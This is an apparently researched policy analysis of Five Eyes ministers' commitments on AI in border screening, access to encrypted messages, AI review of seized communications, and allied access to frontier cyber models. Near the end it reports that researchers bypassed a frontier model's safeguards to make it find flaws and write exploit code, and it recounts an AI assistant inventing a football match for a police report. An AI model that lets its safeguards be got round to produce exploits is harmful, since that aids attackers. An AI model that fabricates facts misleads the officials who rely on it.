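Most dark vessels are innocent, because many fishing boats and yachts don't have to carry AIS, transmitters break, and receivers miss signals. An operator therefore checks the evidence, perhaps sends an aircraft to look, and then considers whether a patrol boat can get there in time. At 20 knots, a patrol boat needs ten hours to cover 200 nautical miles, and the target may have landed its cargo by then, so a less suspicious vessel nearby can be the better one to intercept.

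Stotles' *Coastal Maritime ISR Service* describes a UK Home Office tender for a network of sensors that detects vessels automatically, whether or not they report their positions. The supplier would have six months to get the network fully working. The service would also watch one high-priority stretch of water for Border Security Command, which Britain created mainly to fight people-smuggling gangs, so drug boats may not be the main target. Canada is funding maritime surveillance by its coast guard, especially in the north, according to the Government of Canada's *Delivering on the Canadian Coast Guard’s Expanded Security Responsibilities* (2026).

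In one US drug seizure, an uncrewed Saildrone boat helped the Navy track a suspected smuggling vessel carrying $81 million worth of cocaine, according to the trade site DroneLife (2026). This is encouraging, but a single success does not show how many smugglers the drones missed, or whether a patrol aircraft would have found this one anyway.

Agencies could estimate how many smugglers they miss by having their own crews pose as smugglers. The crews would cross a stretch of water with AIS switched off, without warning the operators, and the agency would count how many the system detected. That detection rate, for example seven out of ten, would be more informative than any of these announcements.

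### From shipping records to an open container

Cargo screening usually starts before the ship arrives. Carriers and importers send customs shipping records that list the goods, their sender, recipient and weight, and the ports they have passed through. Software uses these details to calculate a risk score. In older systems, officers write the scoring rules, for example by adding points for a first-time importer or a route that makes no commercial sense. A machine-learning model is instead trained on the results of past inspections to weight each detail, and may detect combinations that no officer would think to write a rule for.

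A model trained on past inspections learns most about the kinds of smuggling officers are already good at catching, because they mostly open containers they already suspect. It can also miss drugs hidden in a legitimate company's container, because nothing in the company's records would raise the score. Smugglers sometimes put bags of cocaine in such a container and have an accomplice at the port of arrival remove them before the owner collects it.

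High-scoring containers go through an X-ray scanner big enough for a lorry. Dense materials absorb more of the beam than light ones. A scanner that uses two X-ray energies can also roughly separate metal from organic material such as food, plastic and drugs. Software compares the image with the declared contents, or with earlier shipments of the same goods, and marks anything that doesn't fit, such as a solid block among loose sacks or a wall that is too thick. Cocaine is easier to spot inside a metal machine than among bags of coffee, because coffee is organic too.

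An officer then reviews the marked image, the score and any tip-off, and can release the container, order a dog search or a chemical swab, or have the container unpacked. Unpacking can take hours and delays an importer who has probably done nothing wrong. Parcels go through similar stages much faster, often with only a few words of description from an unknown sender.

### Opening 200 containers: an invented example

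Suppose ten of 10,000 containers hold drugs and officers have time to open 200. If they choose at random, they will find 0.2 of the ten on average. Now suppose a model ranks all the containers by risk, and four of the ten are among its top 200. Officers who open those 200 will find 20 times as many as by chance, but they will also open 196 containers without drugs and miss the other six that hold them.

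In a real case, the officers would know about the four but not the six. They would see the same result if 100 of the containers held drugs and the model were far worse.

| | If 10 containers hold drugs | If 100 containers hold drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average finds from 200 random openings | 0.2 | 2 |
| Finds from the model's top 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Loads that get through despite the model | 6 | 96 |
| Model's finds compared with chance | 20 times as many | Twice as many |

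Officers can tell these cases apart by inspecting some containers at random. Suppose 10,000 containers arrive every week, and officers use 20 of their 200 weekly inspections on containers picked at random. Over a year they will open 1,040 this way, and should find about one load if ten of each week's containers hold drugs, or about ten if 100 do. One find is too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between one and ten is large enough to show whether the model is any good. Officers should miss few loads by doing this, because they can skip the 20 lowest-ranked containers in the top 200, which are the least likely of that group to hold drugs.

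Random checks also uncover smuggling methods missing from the model's training data, which officers can then add. The checks make smuggling harder for people who have learned what a low-risk shipment looks like. Customs could check many more randomly chosen containers by X-raying them instead of unpacking them, but this would miss anything the scanner cannot show.

### Synthetic drugs and the Pacific route

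The synthetic drugs and precursors that the ministers singled out are especially hard to find by these methods. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so a small parcel can replace a much larger load of heroin. Precursors take up more space, but many have lawful uses. A company can buy a drum of chemicals legally and declare it correctly, so that the X-ray image matches the paperwork, and then sell it to a drug maker.

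The ministers call this "diversion". In the text published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, they propose better regulation of the industries involved as one remedy. AI could help by flagging buyers who order far more of a chemical than their business could use. Investigators would need sales and company records from the countries where the chemicals are made, which port scanners in Australia and Canada cannot provide.

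Ketamine, which doctors and vets use legally as an anaesthetic, shows how fast the drug market can change. Border Force detected 1,907 kilograms of it at the border between July 2025 and March 2026, up from 537 kilograms in the same months a year earlier, according to *ABF Commissioner Opening Statement* (Gavan Reynolds, 2026). A risk model trained on earlier years would have had few ketamine shipments to learn from.

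The ministers also mentioned the Pacific route, where authorities detected 20 tonnes of cocaine offshore in the same nine months, probably bound for Australia and New Zealand. That is more than the 14 tonnes of all major drugs that Border Force detected at the border, which is a good reason to watch the sea as well as the ports. But Reynolds does not explain who found the cocaine or how, and drones may not have been involved.

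Australia plans to give Bluebottle sea drones to Fiji's military in early 2027, according to PINA's *Australian sea drones to combat Pacific drug crime* (2026). They will support Waqa Moana, a Pacific-led initiative against organised crime and drug trafficking, to which Australia pledged A$600 million in September. This plan is the clearest link between the drones and the ministers' promise on drugs. Like Australia, Fiji will need enough crewed boats to act on what the drones detect, but it has a smaller budget.

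### Why seizures are a poor measure

The Australian Border Force tends to describe its success against drugs by weight. Its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* (2026), for instance, reports 14 detections totalling 182 kilograms over one long weekend in January. The agency's statements to the Senate do not show how much it found through risk scores, X-ray software, dogs or tip-offs.

The amount of drugs seized depends on both how much smugglers send and what share officers catch, so neither can be worked out from the seizure total alone. If smugglers send 100 tonnes and officers catch 10 per cent, they seize 10 tonnes and 90 get through. If smugglers then send 200 tonnes and officers catch 7.5 per cent, seizures rise to 15 tonnes, but 185 get through. The jump in ketamine seizures could therefore reflect more smuggling, better detection or a few unusually large shipments.

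A fall in seizures would be just as ambiguous. Reynolds presents the drugs seized as an achievement, and a 35 per cent fall in illegal fishing incursions as a sign that fishers are "hearing the message". Both claims may be right, but an agency that can credit a rise to detection and a fall to deterrence can report either change as a success.

The estimates of the seizures' value in money are also hard to reconcile. Reynolds (2025), in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, valued the harm avoided by stopping 24 tonnes of drugs and precursors at A$6.5 billion, or about A$270,000 a kilogram. Six months later the commissioner put the figure at A$33 billion for 14 tonnes, or about A$2.4 million a kilogram. Even if the later estimate also covers the 20 tonnes found offshore, the value per kilogram more than tripled. A different mix of drugs might account for some of the increase, since precursors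 can be heavy but worth little, but neither statement explains the calculation.

Drug consumption is closer to what governments want to change. Chemists can estimate it from traces in a city's sewage, and a lasting fall after a run of big seizures would be some evidence that the seizures had reduced supply. Higher street prices would also be some evidence, because a shortage should push prices up.

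Neither of these isolates the effect of AI. Customs agencies could test that directly by hiding harmless packages in containers and parcels, without telling the officers on duty, and publishing the share that officers find each year. An outsider could then compare a port's results before and after it introduced new software, without the agency having to disclose which details raise a container's score.

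## Obtaining criminals' communications and analysing them with AI

Detectives usually want to find the people who ordered a drug shipment, and those people's messages can be the best evidence. In the conclusion of the Sydney communiqué, the ministers recognise that private communication technologies protect privacy, then reaffirm that lawful access to data "remains essential". AI can help detectives get through millions of messages, but only once somebody has obtained them in readable form, and the fiercest arguments are about how governments do that.

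### End-to-end encryption and the ways past it

Most email providers can read the messages they store, so a court can order them to hand over the text. On an end-to-end encrypted service such as Signal, the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. The company running the service cannot read the messages, but it may still hold metadata, such as who contacted whom and when.

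Apple's Advanced Data Protection applies the same idea to files in iCloud, its online storage service. Users' devices create and keep the keys, so Apple cannot open the accounts even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

Police can start with a warrant or production order, which requires a company to hand over what it has. For an encrypted service, that may be little more than a name, an internet address and some login times. A government can also order the company to build or keep the ability to read messages, the power in dispute in Britain and Canada.

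The other approach is to obtain messages from the sender's or recipient's device, where they are readable. Police can seize and unlock a phone, or infiltrate a messaging service. They used both methods against Joseph Kearney, a Northern Irish drug dealer. After an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency infiltrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, police identified Kearney as a user and searched his home in June 2020. They found cannabis, more than £250,000 in cash and a phone with messages about money laundering. He was sentenced to four and a half years in October 2026, according to 4ni's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026).

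### The law in the five countries

All five countries let police obtain stored data with legal authority. They differ more on whether the state can make a company change its systems.

| Country | Power over companies' systems | Main limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Technical capability notices under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | A notice must be necessary and proportionate | In force; Apple is challenging its notice |
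| Canada | Bill C-22: rules for "core providers", and ministerial orders to any provider | No "systemic vulnerability" | Not yet law |
| Australia | Technical capability notices under a 2018 law | No "systemic weakness" | In force |
| United States | A 1994 law, CALEA, makes telecommunications carriers build in wiretapping | Excludes messaging services | In force |
| New Zealand | A 2013 law makes network operators build in interception | Operators need only decrypt what they encrypted themselves | In force |

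Britain's dispute with Apple became public in early 2025, when newspapers reported that the Home Office had ordered the company to keep the ability to read iCloud data. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that February and took the dispute to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Ministers refused for almost two years to say whether the order existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that it did, rejecting the argument that confirmation would damage national security.

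The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple's first claim ended because circumstances had changed, but the company began a second in July 2026, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have brought a separate challenge. The contents of the notice remain secret. Users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), so British users have weaker protection for now.

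A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. That description is fair for accounts whose keys Apple already holds. But Advanced Data Protection is designed to remove that ability, so an order to maintain the ability effectively bars Apple from offering the feature.

Canada has no general law of this kind, and Bill C-22 would create one. Public Safety Canada set out the government's case for it in *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), a briefing for Gary Anandasangaree, the minister who later went to Sydney. Under the bill, police could obtain a customer's name and address if a judge agreed there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, a lower standard than the current "reasonable grounds to believe". Core providers, such as phone companies, would have to be able to locate phones and intercept calls.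 The minister could also order any provider to build a particular capability, with the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official.

The bill would also allow rules requiring core providers to keep metadata, but not the content of messages or browsing history. The original bill limited the retention period to one year, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026). The House of Commons reduced it to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December and sent it back to the House with amendments. The most important amendment would require the government to be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate. Ministers oppose it, and police groups had asked senators to reject the standard, according to Geist's *No Compromise* (2026).

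Companies could refuse to do anything that would create a "systemic vulnerability", so how much they could refuse depends on how that term is defined. Senators broadened the definition, but *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) points out that it still leaves out risks that affect only people subject to a warrant. This exclusion could put other people at risk too, because a company that can unlock one suspect's messages on an encrypted app must have a method that would work on other users of the app, and someone else could steal or misuse that method.

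Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment stating that Part 2 of the bill, which covers technical capabilities, could not force providers to decrypt information or weaken encryption. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. According to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026), Senator Tony Dean argues both that the amendment would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the bill cannot affect encryption, the amendment would not have taken any powers from the police.

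Canada is only catching up with its partners on phone networks, as supporters of the bill say, but this is less true of messaging. Geist, a law professor who opposes much of the bill, notes that it borrows its decryption clause from CALEA, an American law, and applies it to messaging services that CALEA excludes. Signal has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. Canada would be stricter than its partners about access to customers' names and addresses. It would require a judge's approval, which Public Safety Canada says none of the other four countries does.

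### How the ministers' wording changed

Lawful access had its own heading in the 2024 communiqué. In the text from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the ministers promised to maintain "tightly-controlled lawful access to communications content" and gave terrorism and child abuse as examples of relevant crimes.

In 2025 the ministers no longer used the phrase "lawful access". According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs, they recognised that secure communications help protect privacy, and undertook only to maintain a "shared understanding" of what these technologies mean for law enforcement. They met in London less than three weeks after Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. The dispute over that demand may explain the mild wording, though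 the ministers gave no reason for it. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

In the 2026 text, the ministers kept the recognition of privacy, added "other fundamental rights", and committed to work with industry so that access capabilities "are maintained". They also dropped "tightly-controlled" and replaced "communications content" with the broader word "data", which could include metadata and location records as well as messages. This commitment is firmer than the one in 2025, but the ministers did not say whether it extends to end-to-end encryption, the point on which their countries' laws differ most.

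### Reading 28 million messages

The best-documented large case is AN0M, an encrypted messaging app for criminals that the FBI secretly controlled. The app sent a copy of every message to the police. iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting* reports a total of about 28 million messages from more than 11,000 users worldwide. Fletcher (2024), an opposition politician, told parliament that the Australian operation, called Ironside, had led to charges against 392 people for 2,355 offences by June 2024. Police also seized over A$55.6 million in cash, according to AAP's *Bad news for alleged criminals nabbed in AN0M app sting*.

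At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 43 working years to read them all. It is unclear how much of the sorting AI did, and the operation ended in June 2021, before today's language models existed. The Australian Federal Police (AFP) have disclosed more about their use of AI in other cases. By December 2024, they had used it to help translate six million Spanish-language emails and review 7,000 hours of video, according to GMX.

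To analyse a collection like this, technicians first copy the data and calculate a hash of the copy, so that anyone can later check that nobody has altered it. The AFP keep seized material on systems disconnected from other networks, according to IT Brief Australia. Software then transcribes voice notes, reads the words in photographs and translates foreign languages, so that detectives can search everything as text.

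Investigators then have to find the relevant messages. A keyword search for "cocaine" misses messages that use another word for it. A language model can instead convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. A detective who searches for talk of a shipment may then find "the fridges land on Tuesday". Other software picks out names, phone numbers, addresses and bank accounts and maps who deals with whom. It can also flag two accounts as possibly belonging to one person because they share a photograph, a nickname and a daily routine. A large language model can summarise a conversation or answer a detective's questions about it.

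Mistakes build up because each program works on the output of the one before. If transcription, translation, search and linking each handled 95 per cent of messages correctly, and their errors were unrelated, about 81 per cent of messages would pass through all four without error. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), the AFP lists transcription, translation, text recognition and limited use of a language model among its tools, and requires a person to review the results. It does not publish detailed uses, which it considers sensitive, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough that review is.

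### What investigators must check

A detective should check the original message before relying on a translation or summary, and ask a fluent speaker to read any passage that could decide the case. Criminals use slang, jokes and half-finished sentences, and a translation that drops one "not" can turn a refusal into an agreement. The detective also needs the surrounding messages, because a model may pick out one threatening line from a friendly argument.

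The most dangerous mistake is to attribute a message to the wrong person. IBTimes UK's *How One Missing Underscore Sent an Innocent Man to Jail* (2026) reports that Brandon Klayme was convicted of child-related offences because investigators made a mistake over a username, and was later acquitted on appeal. AI did not cause this error, but software that links accounts to people could repeat a similar one across thousands of accounts. Police should look for evidence outside the messages, such as a phone bill, a delivery address or camera footage, before they name a suspect.

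They also need to check the messages the software set aside. Suppose it marks nearly all of the 28 million messages as irrelevant, and officers read a random sample of 3,000 of those. If they find nothing relevant, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the discarded messages is relevant. That could still mean almost 28,000 relevant messages were discarded, and a few of them might clear someone.

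Conversations between lawyers and clients are usually privileged, so a separate team has to filter them out before investigators see the messages. The exception is when the lawyer takes part in the crime. *Former Perth lawyer jailed over encrypted messages with bikie gang* (Doraisamy, 2026) describes an Operation Ironside case in which a court found a former lawyer guilty of trying to obstruct justice. Software that excluded every message from a lawyer would miss such a case, but detectives would see the defence's private advice if it excluded none.

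### Disclosure and AI-derived evidence in court

In all five countries, prosecutors have some duty to disclose material that could help the defence. In England and Wales, they must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the accused. This rule is older than modern AI and is hard to apply when AI selects which messages prosecutors read. A prosecutor who has read only the 500 messages that a program selected cannot know whether an unread message supports the defendant's alibi.

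At a minimum, the defence needs the original messages behind each translation or summary, the name and version of the software, the searches that officers ran, and a record of what they checked by hand. It should also be able to run its own searches on the whole collection, with other people's private information removed. Police can reasonably keep some methods secret to protect future operations, but they should not ask a court to rely on the software's conclusion while withholding what the defence needs to challenge it.

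The main AN0M litigation concerned how police obtained the messages rather than how they analysed them. Two defendants argued that the police had intercepted their communications illegally. They lost in South Australia's courts, but in November 2024 the High Court, Australia's highest, agreed to hear an appeal. Balani reports in *AN0M in the High Court* that a fortnight later the government introduced a bill to confirm that the police had acted lawfully, and parliament passed it within days.

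The Australian Parliament's *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* (2024) deems police conduct that would otherwise have been unlawful "to have always been valid and lawful". The defendants also challenged the Act, but the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld it in October 2025 in *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025). The Act protected hundreds of prosecutions, but it changed the rules after the defendants had won the right to argue their case. That is a poor precedent for evidence from newer and less familiar tools.

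English judges faced a similar problem with EncroChat, because British law bars most intercepted messages from trials. In 2021 the Court of Appeal allowed the evidence, ruling that police had taken the messages from storage on the phones, not while they were in transit.

The clearest official finding of an AI error in policing comes from outside the courts and concerns an intelligence report. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had produced a fictitious football match. His force had cited the match in its case for barring Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a game in Birmingham. The chief inspector of constabulary, who reviewed the affair at the Home Secretary's request, also found errors unrelated to AI. A false link between two anonymous accounts would be much harder to spot than the fictitious match, which could easily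 have been checked against public football results.

### Lost evidence and weaker security

Police and ministers say investigators are losing evidence they have a legal right to obtain. In one of Public Safety Canada's examples, the Canadian intelligence service had a warrant to track a phone in a terrorism case, but the phone company had no way to do it. In another, a missing 16-year-old girl made an emergency call, and the company could not provide the last location of her phone. A politician quoted on openparliament.ca says cases have gone cold because companies never built the systems to obey court orders.

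These examples support the case for better location tracking, but none shows that encryption was the obstacle. AN0M is better evidence that encryption can hinder investigations. The app's users spoke freely because they believed nobody else could read their messages, and those messages led to thousands of charges. Other encrypted services presumably carry similar conversations that police never see. Nobody outside government can say how many, and CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that criticises the bill, has asked the government for a systematic record of its evidence.

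Cryptographers reply that a key works for anyone who has it, whether police officer or thief. If Apple can open every account, so can a corrupt employee or an intruder who reaches the right part of its systems, and a foreign government can legally demand the same access. This has happened with phone networks. In 2024, according to US agencies, hackers linked to China broke into American carriers and copied information that the carriers had gathered under court orders. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports that a researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian digital rights group, argues that AI-driven cyber threats have grown since June and make built-in weaknesses even riskier.

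The Canadian government responds that companies already help the police through improvised arrangements, and that common standards would be safer. Common standards may be safer for phone networks, which have interception systems anyway, but the argument is much less convincing for end-to-end encryption, which is safest when only the sender and recipient can decrypt the messages.

Infiltrating criminal services avoids most of this problem because it leaves ordinary people's apps alone. But AN0M caught people who bought special phones from other criminals, and would not have caught a teenager using a popular free app to plan an attack.

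### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. Governments could record every warrant that produced nothing readable, along with the reason and how the case ended. This would show how often the reason was encryption and how often a company had deleted its records. Another factual question is whether criminals would abandon a service with built-in access. Officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services, while opponents expect the more careful ones to leave first.

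Better figures would not end the argument. Two people could agree that an access system would solve 200 serious crimes a year and carry a 1 per cent annual risk of exposing ten million people's messages, and still disagree about whether to build it, because one gives more weight to the victims of those crimes and the other to the people whose messages could be exposed.

They may also disagree about who should decide. The British government says such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a reasonable view of who should have authority, but Parliament cannot guarantee that only the police will use a key it orders Apple to keep.

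### When data and leads cross borders

Formal requests between countries have the clearest checks. Under Bill C-22, Canada's Department of Justice would first examine a foreign government's request for a Canadian customer's details. A Canadian judge would then apply the same test as for Canadian police, and could order a second hearing on whether to send the data abroad. CIPPIC still wants more transparency and tighter limits on what foreign governments can ask for. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let investigators in one country send certain orders directly to companies in the other, which is faster but bypasses the local judge.

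Joint operations are harder to supervise. Davis (2025) argues in *The High Court of Australia Paves the Way* that the AN0M ruling validates global "outsourcing", in which police in one country benefit from surveillance that another country carried out under its own rules. A defendant may then have to challenge foreign officers' methods in a court with little power to examine them.

AI-derived leads can also be hard to check when police share them without the underlying evidence. Suppose Australian software links two accounts to a man in Toronto, and the Australian police pass on only his name. Canadian detectives cannot see the translation or the match behind it, and a judge who reads that "a trusted partner" identified him may not realise that a model made the connection. If the Canadians then share the name with New Zealand, which mentions it to Australia, the Australian police may mistake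 it for independent confirmation of their original lead.

An agency that sends a lead to another country should attach the original messages, name the software used and state which steps a person has checked. Both agencies should record where the lead goes, so that they can correct it everywhere if it proves wrong. The five countries' intelligence watchdogs meet to compare methods, but each can inspect only its own country's agencies, so none can trace a lead through every country it reaches.

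Secrecy can also limit what legislators learn. Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote to the British tribunal about Apple's case shortly before its September 2026 hearing. According to their letter, which Carmichael and colleagues quote, Britain allowed Apple to brief the American vice president and attorney general about the dispute but prohibited the company from discussing it in further detail with Congress.

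## Getting timely access to frontier models for cyber defence

Speaking about AI in Sydney, Burke told reporters that the time between finding a software flaw and using it in an attack "used to be two and a half years" and is now thought to be about ten hours. If attackers move that fast, defenders need the best tools early, which is presumably why the ministers committed to "timely access to frontier models". But American companies make the most capable of these models, and in June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of them.

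### Where Burke's figure comes from

Burke did not name a source for his figure. The closest match comes from a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created to chart how fast attackers use newly published flaws. *Time To Exploit Approaches Zero* (Agilicus, 2026), a blog post from another security company, gives the site's figures as two and a half years in 2018 and eight hours in 2026. The link to Burke's figure is an inference, but similar numbers were already part of the Australian debate. That May, *Australia's cyber law is stuck in the past* (Harpley and Curtis, 2026) reported a fall from 2.3 years to 20 hours.

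The method explained in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* differs from Burke's description. The clock starts when a flaw appears in the US government's public database, not when someone finds it, so the software's maker may have known about it for months. It stops at the first confirmed sign of an attack. The site also counts only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 3,500 of the 235,000 published since 2018, or 1.5 per cent. A network manager who reads about a new flaw should not assume that an attack will follow the same day, because most flaws are never attacked.

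For each year, the site calculates a median and an average that leaves out the highest and lowest 5 per cent. In 2026, attackers had exploited 68 per cent of the counted flaws on or before the day of publication, so that year's median cannot be above zero. Burke's ten-hour figure is therefore more likely to be an average, or to come from an older version of the site. That version, which Zero Day Clock described on an earlier page, used the earliest date from any source of attack code and treated negative times as zero. Most current records give only a date, so any figure in hours is more precise than the data behind it.

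The comparison between years is also skewed, because researchers have had eight years to spot attacks on flaws from 2018 but only months for those from 2026. Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten flaws published on 1 January, after 1, 2, 5, 10, 30, 200, 500, 800, 1,000 and 1,500 days. The true median is 115 days, but someone who checks on 1 July will have seen only the first five attacks and will calculate a median of five days. The time to exploit would seem to have fallen sharply even if attackers were no faster than before.

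The 2018 figure may be wrong in the other direction. One of the site's sources is a catalogue of exploited flaws that the US cyber agency, CISA, started in November 2021. According to Zero Day Clock, it treats the date CISA added a flaw as the date of the attack. A flaw that attackers exploited within a week in mid-2018 could therefore appear to have taken more than three years to exploit. The effect may be small, since the catalogue supplies only 7 per cent of the site's dates.

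Other companies measure time to exploit differently. Flashpoint's figure fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025, according to *Time to Exploit Vulnerabilities Drops 94% in Five Years* (ThreatCluster, 2026). *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that Mandiant's fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven by 2025. A negative figure means that attackers typically struck before the flaw was public. Five days before Burke spoke, *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) gave an average of minus 23 hours. Tom's Hardware (2026) had earlier reported an average of just over a day, taken from Epp's site.

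| Source | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Burke | 2.5 years (no date) | about 10 hours |
| Agilicus | 2.5 years (2018) | 8 hours (2026) |
| Harpley and Curtis | 2.3 years (2018) | 20 hours (2026) |
| Gerlach | 2.3 years (2018) | minus 23 hours (2026) |
| Tom's Hardware | nearly 1 year (2021) | just over 1 day (2026) |
| Flashpoint, in ThreatCluster | 745 days (2020) | 44 days (2025) |
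| Mandiant, in xm4ch1ne | 63 days (2018–19) | minus 7 days (2025) |

Every series falls, so Burke was right that attackers use new flaws much sooner than they used to. But his two numbers do not reliably measure how much sooner, and they are weak evidence for the effect of AI, which he used them to illustrate. The site's own medians, listed in Resilient Cyber (2026), fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021 and six in 2023, so almost all of the fall came before AI models were much good at writing attacks.

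The negative figures are the most relevant to the ministers' commitment. Installing updates faster does little against a flaw that attackers use before anyone announces it. Defenders have to find such a flaw first, which the newest models do well, or limit how far an intruder can get.

### What the cyber agencies warned

Official cyber security advice describes a smaller change than Burke did. In May 2026 his department told Australian agencies that frontier AI was cutting the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation "from days to hours", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A diagram in *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, shows the same change. The official claim is easier to defend than Burke's comparison because it does not depend on the doubtful figure for 2018.

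On 22 June the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way to Combat Increasingly* (2026). They were forecasting how soon the models would improve, but an executive at the security company TrendAI, quoted by SecurityBrief, took them to mean that the time from vulnerability to exploitation was falling "from years to months".

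*Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists five steps the agencies recommended: connecting fewer systems, installing updates faster, dealing with outdated systems, controlling who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach. None of these requires a frontier model. The agencies also urged organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier and respond to attacks faster.

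Events since then have supported the forecast. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had never broken in.

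The two British findings suggest different priorities. The cyber security centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. The institute's results suggest that good practice may not be enough for much longer, although its simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks may be harder to break into.

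Burke's department made the case for basic security more bluntly in May, telling agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". Three months later it published a communiqué promising to pursue that access. The two positions are compatible if the advice was for ordinary agencies protecting their own systems and the promised access was for specialists who look for unknown flaws. The department may also have changed its mind after June.

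### How the allies lost access in June 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave selected organisations a preview version through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. In early June it expanded the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and health care sectors, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Australian security agencies and the Canadian government gained access at about this time.

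On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

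The ban therefore shut out Americans too. GovCon Wire reported that parts of the US National Security Agency, which had been testing its own networks with Mythos, lost access to the new version.

Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the ban being seen as a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models on general sale, including one from China, could do the same. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have.

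Allied politicians responded within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, described American control over essential technology as a "kill-switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

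G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the first evening, several delegations talked to Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI, but the access scheme was still under discussion, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Even a finished scheme might not have covered all of the Five Eyes, because Australia and New Zealand are not in the G7.

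Lutnick used the same phrase on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The partners were American, and according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, they were more than 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Before the shutdown, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to The Next Web (2026). It also reported that on 26 June OpenAI limited its own new model to customers whom the government approved one by one.

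The US government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed with the American organisations while the company "coordinated" with the government about adding others. Allied agencies were no longer formally banned, but they still could not use Mythos without an informal understanding between Anthropic and the US government. They had no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the controls, according to Information Age.

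### What the other four governments could use

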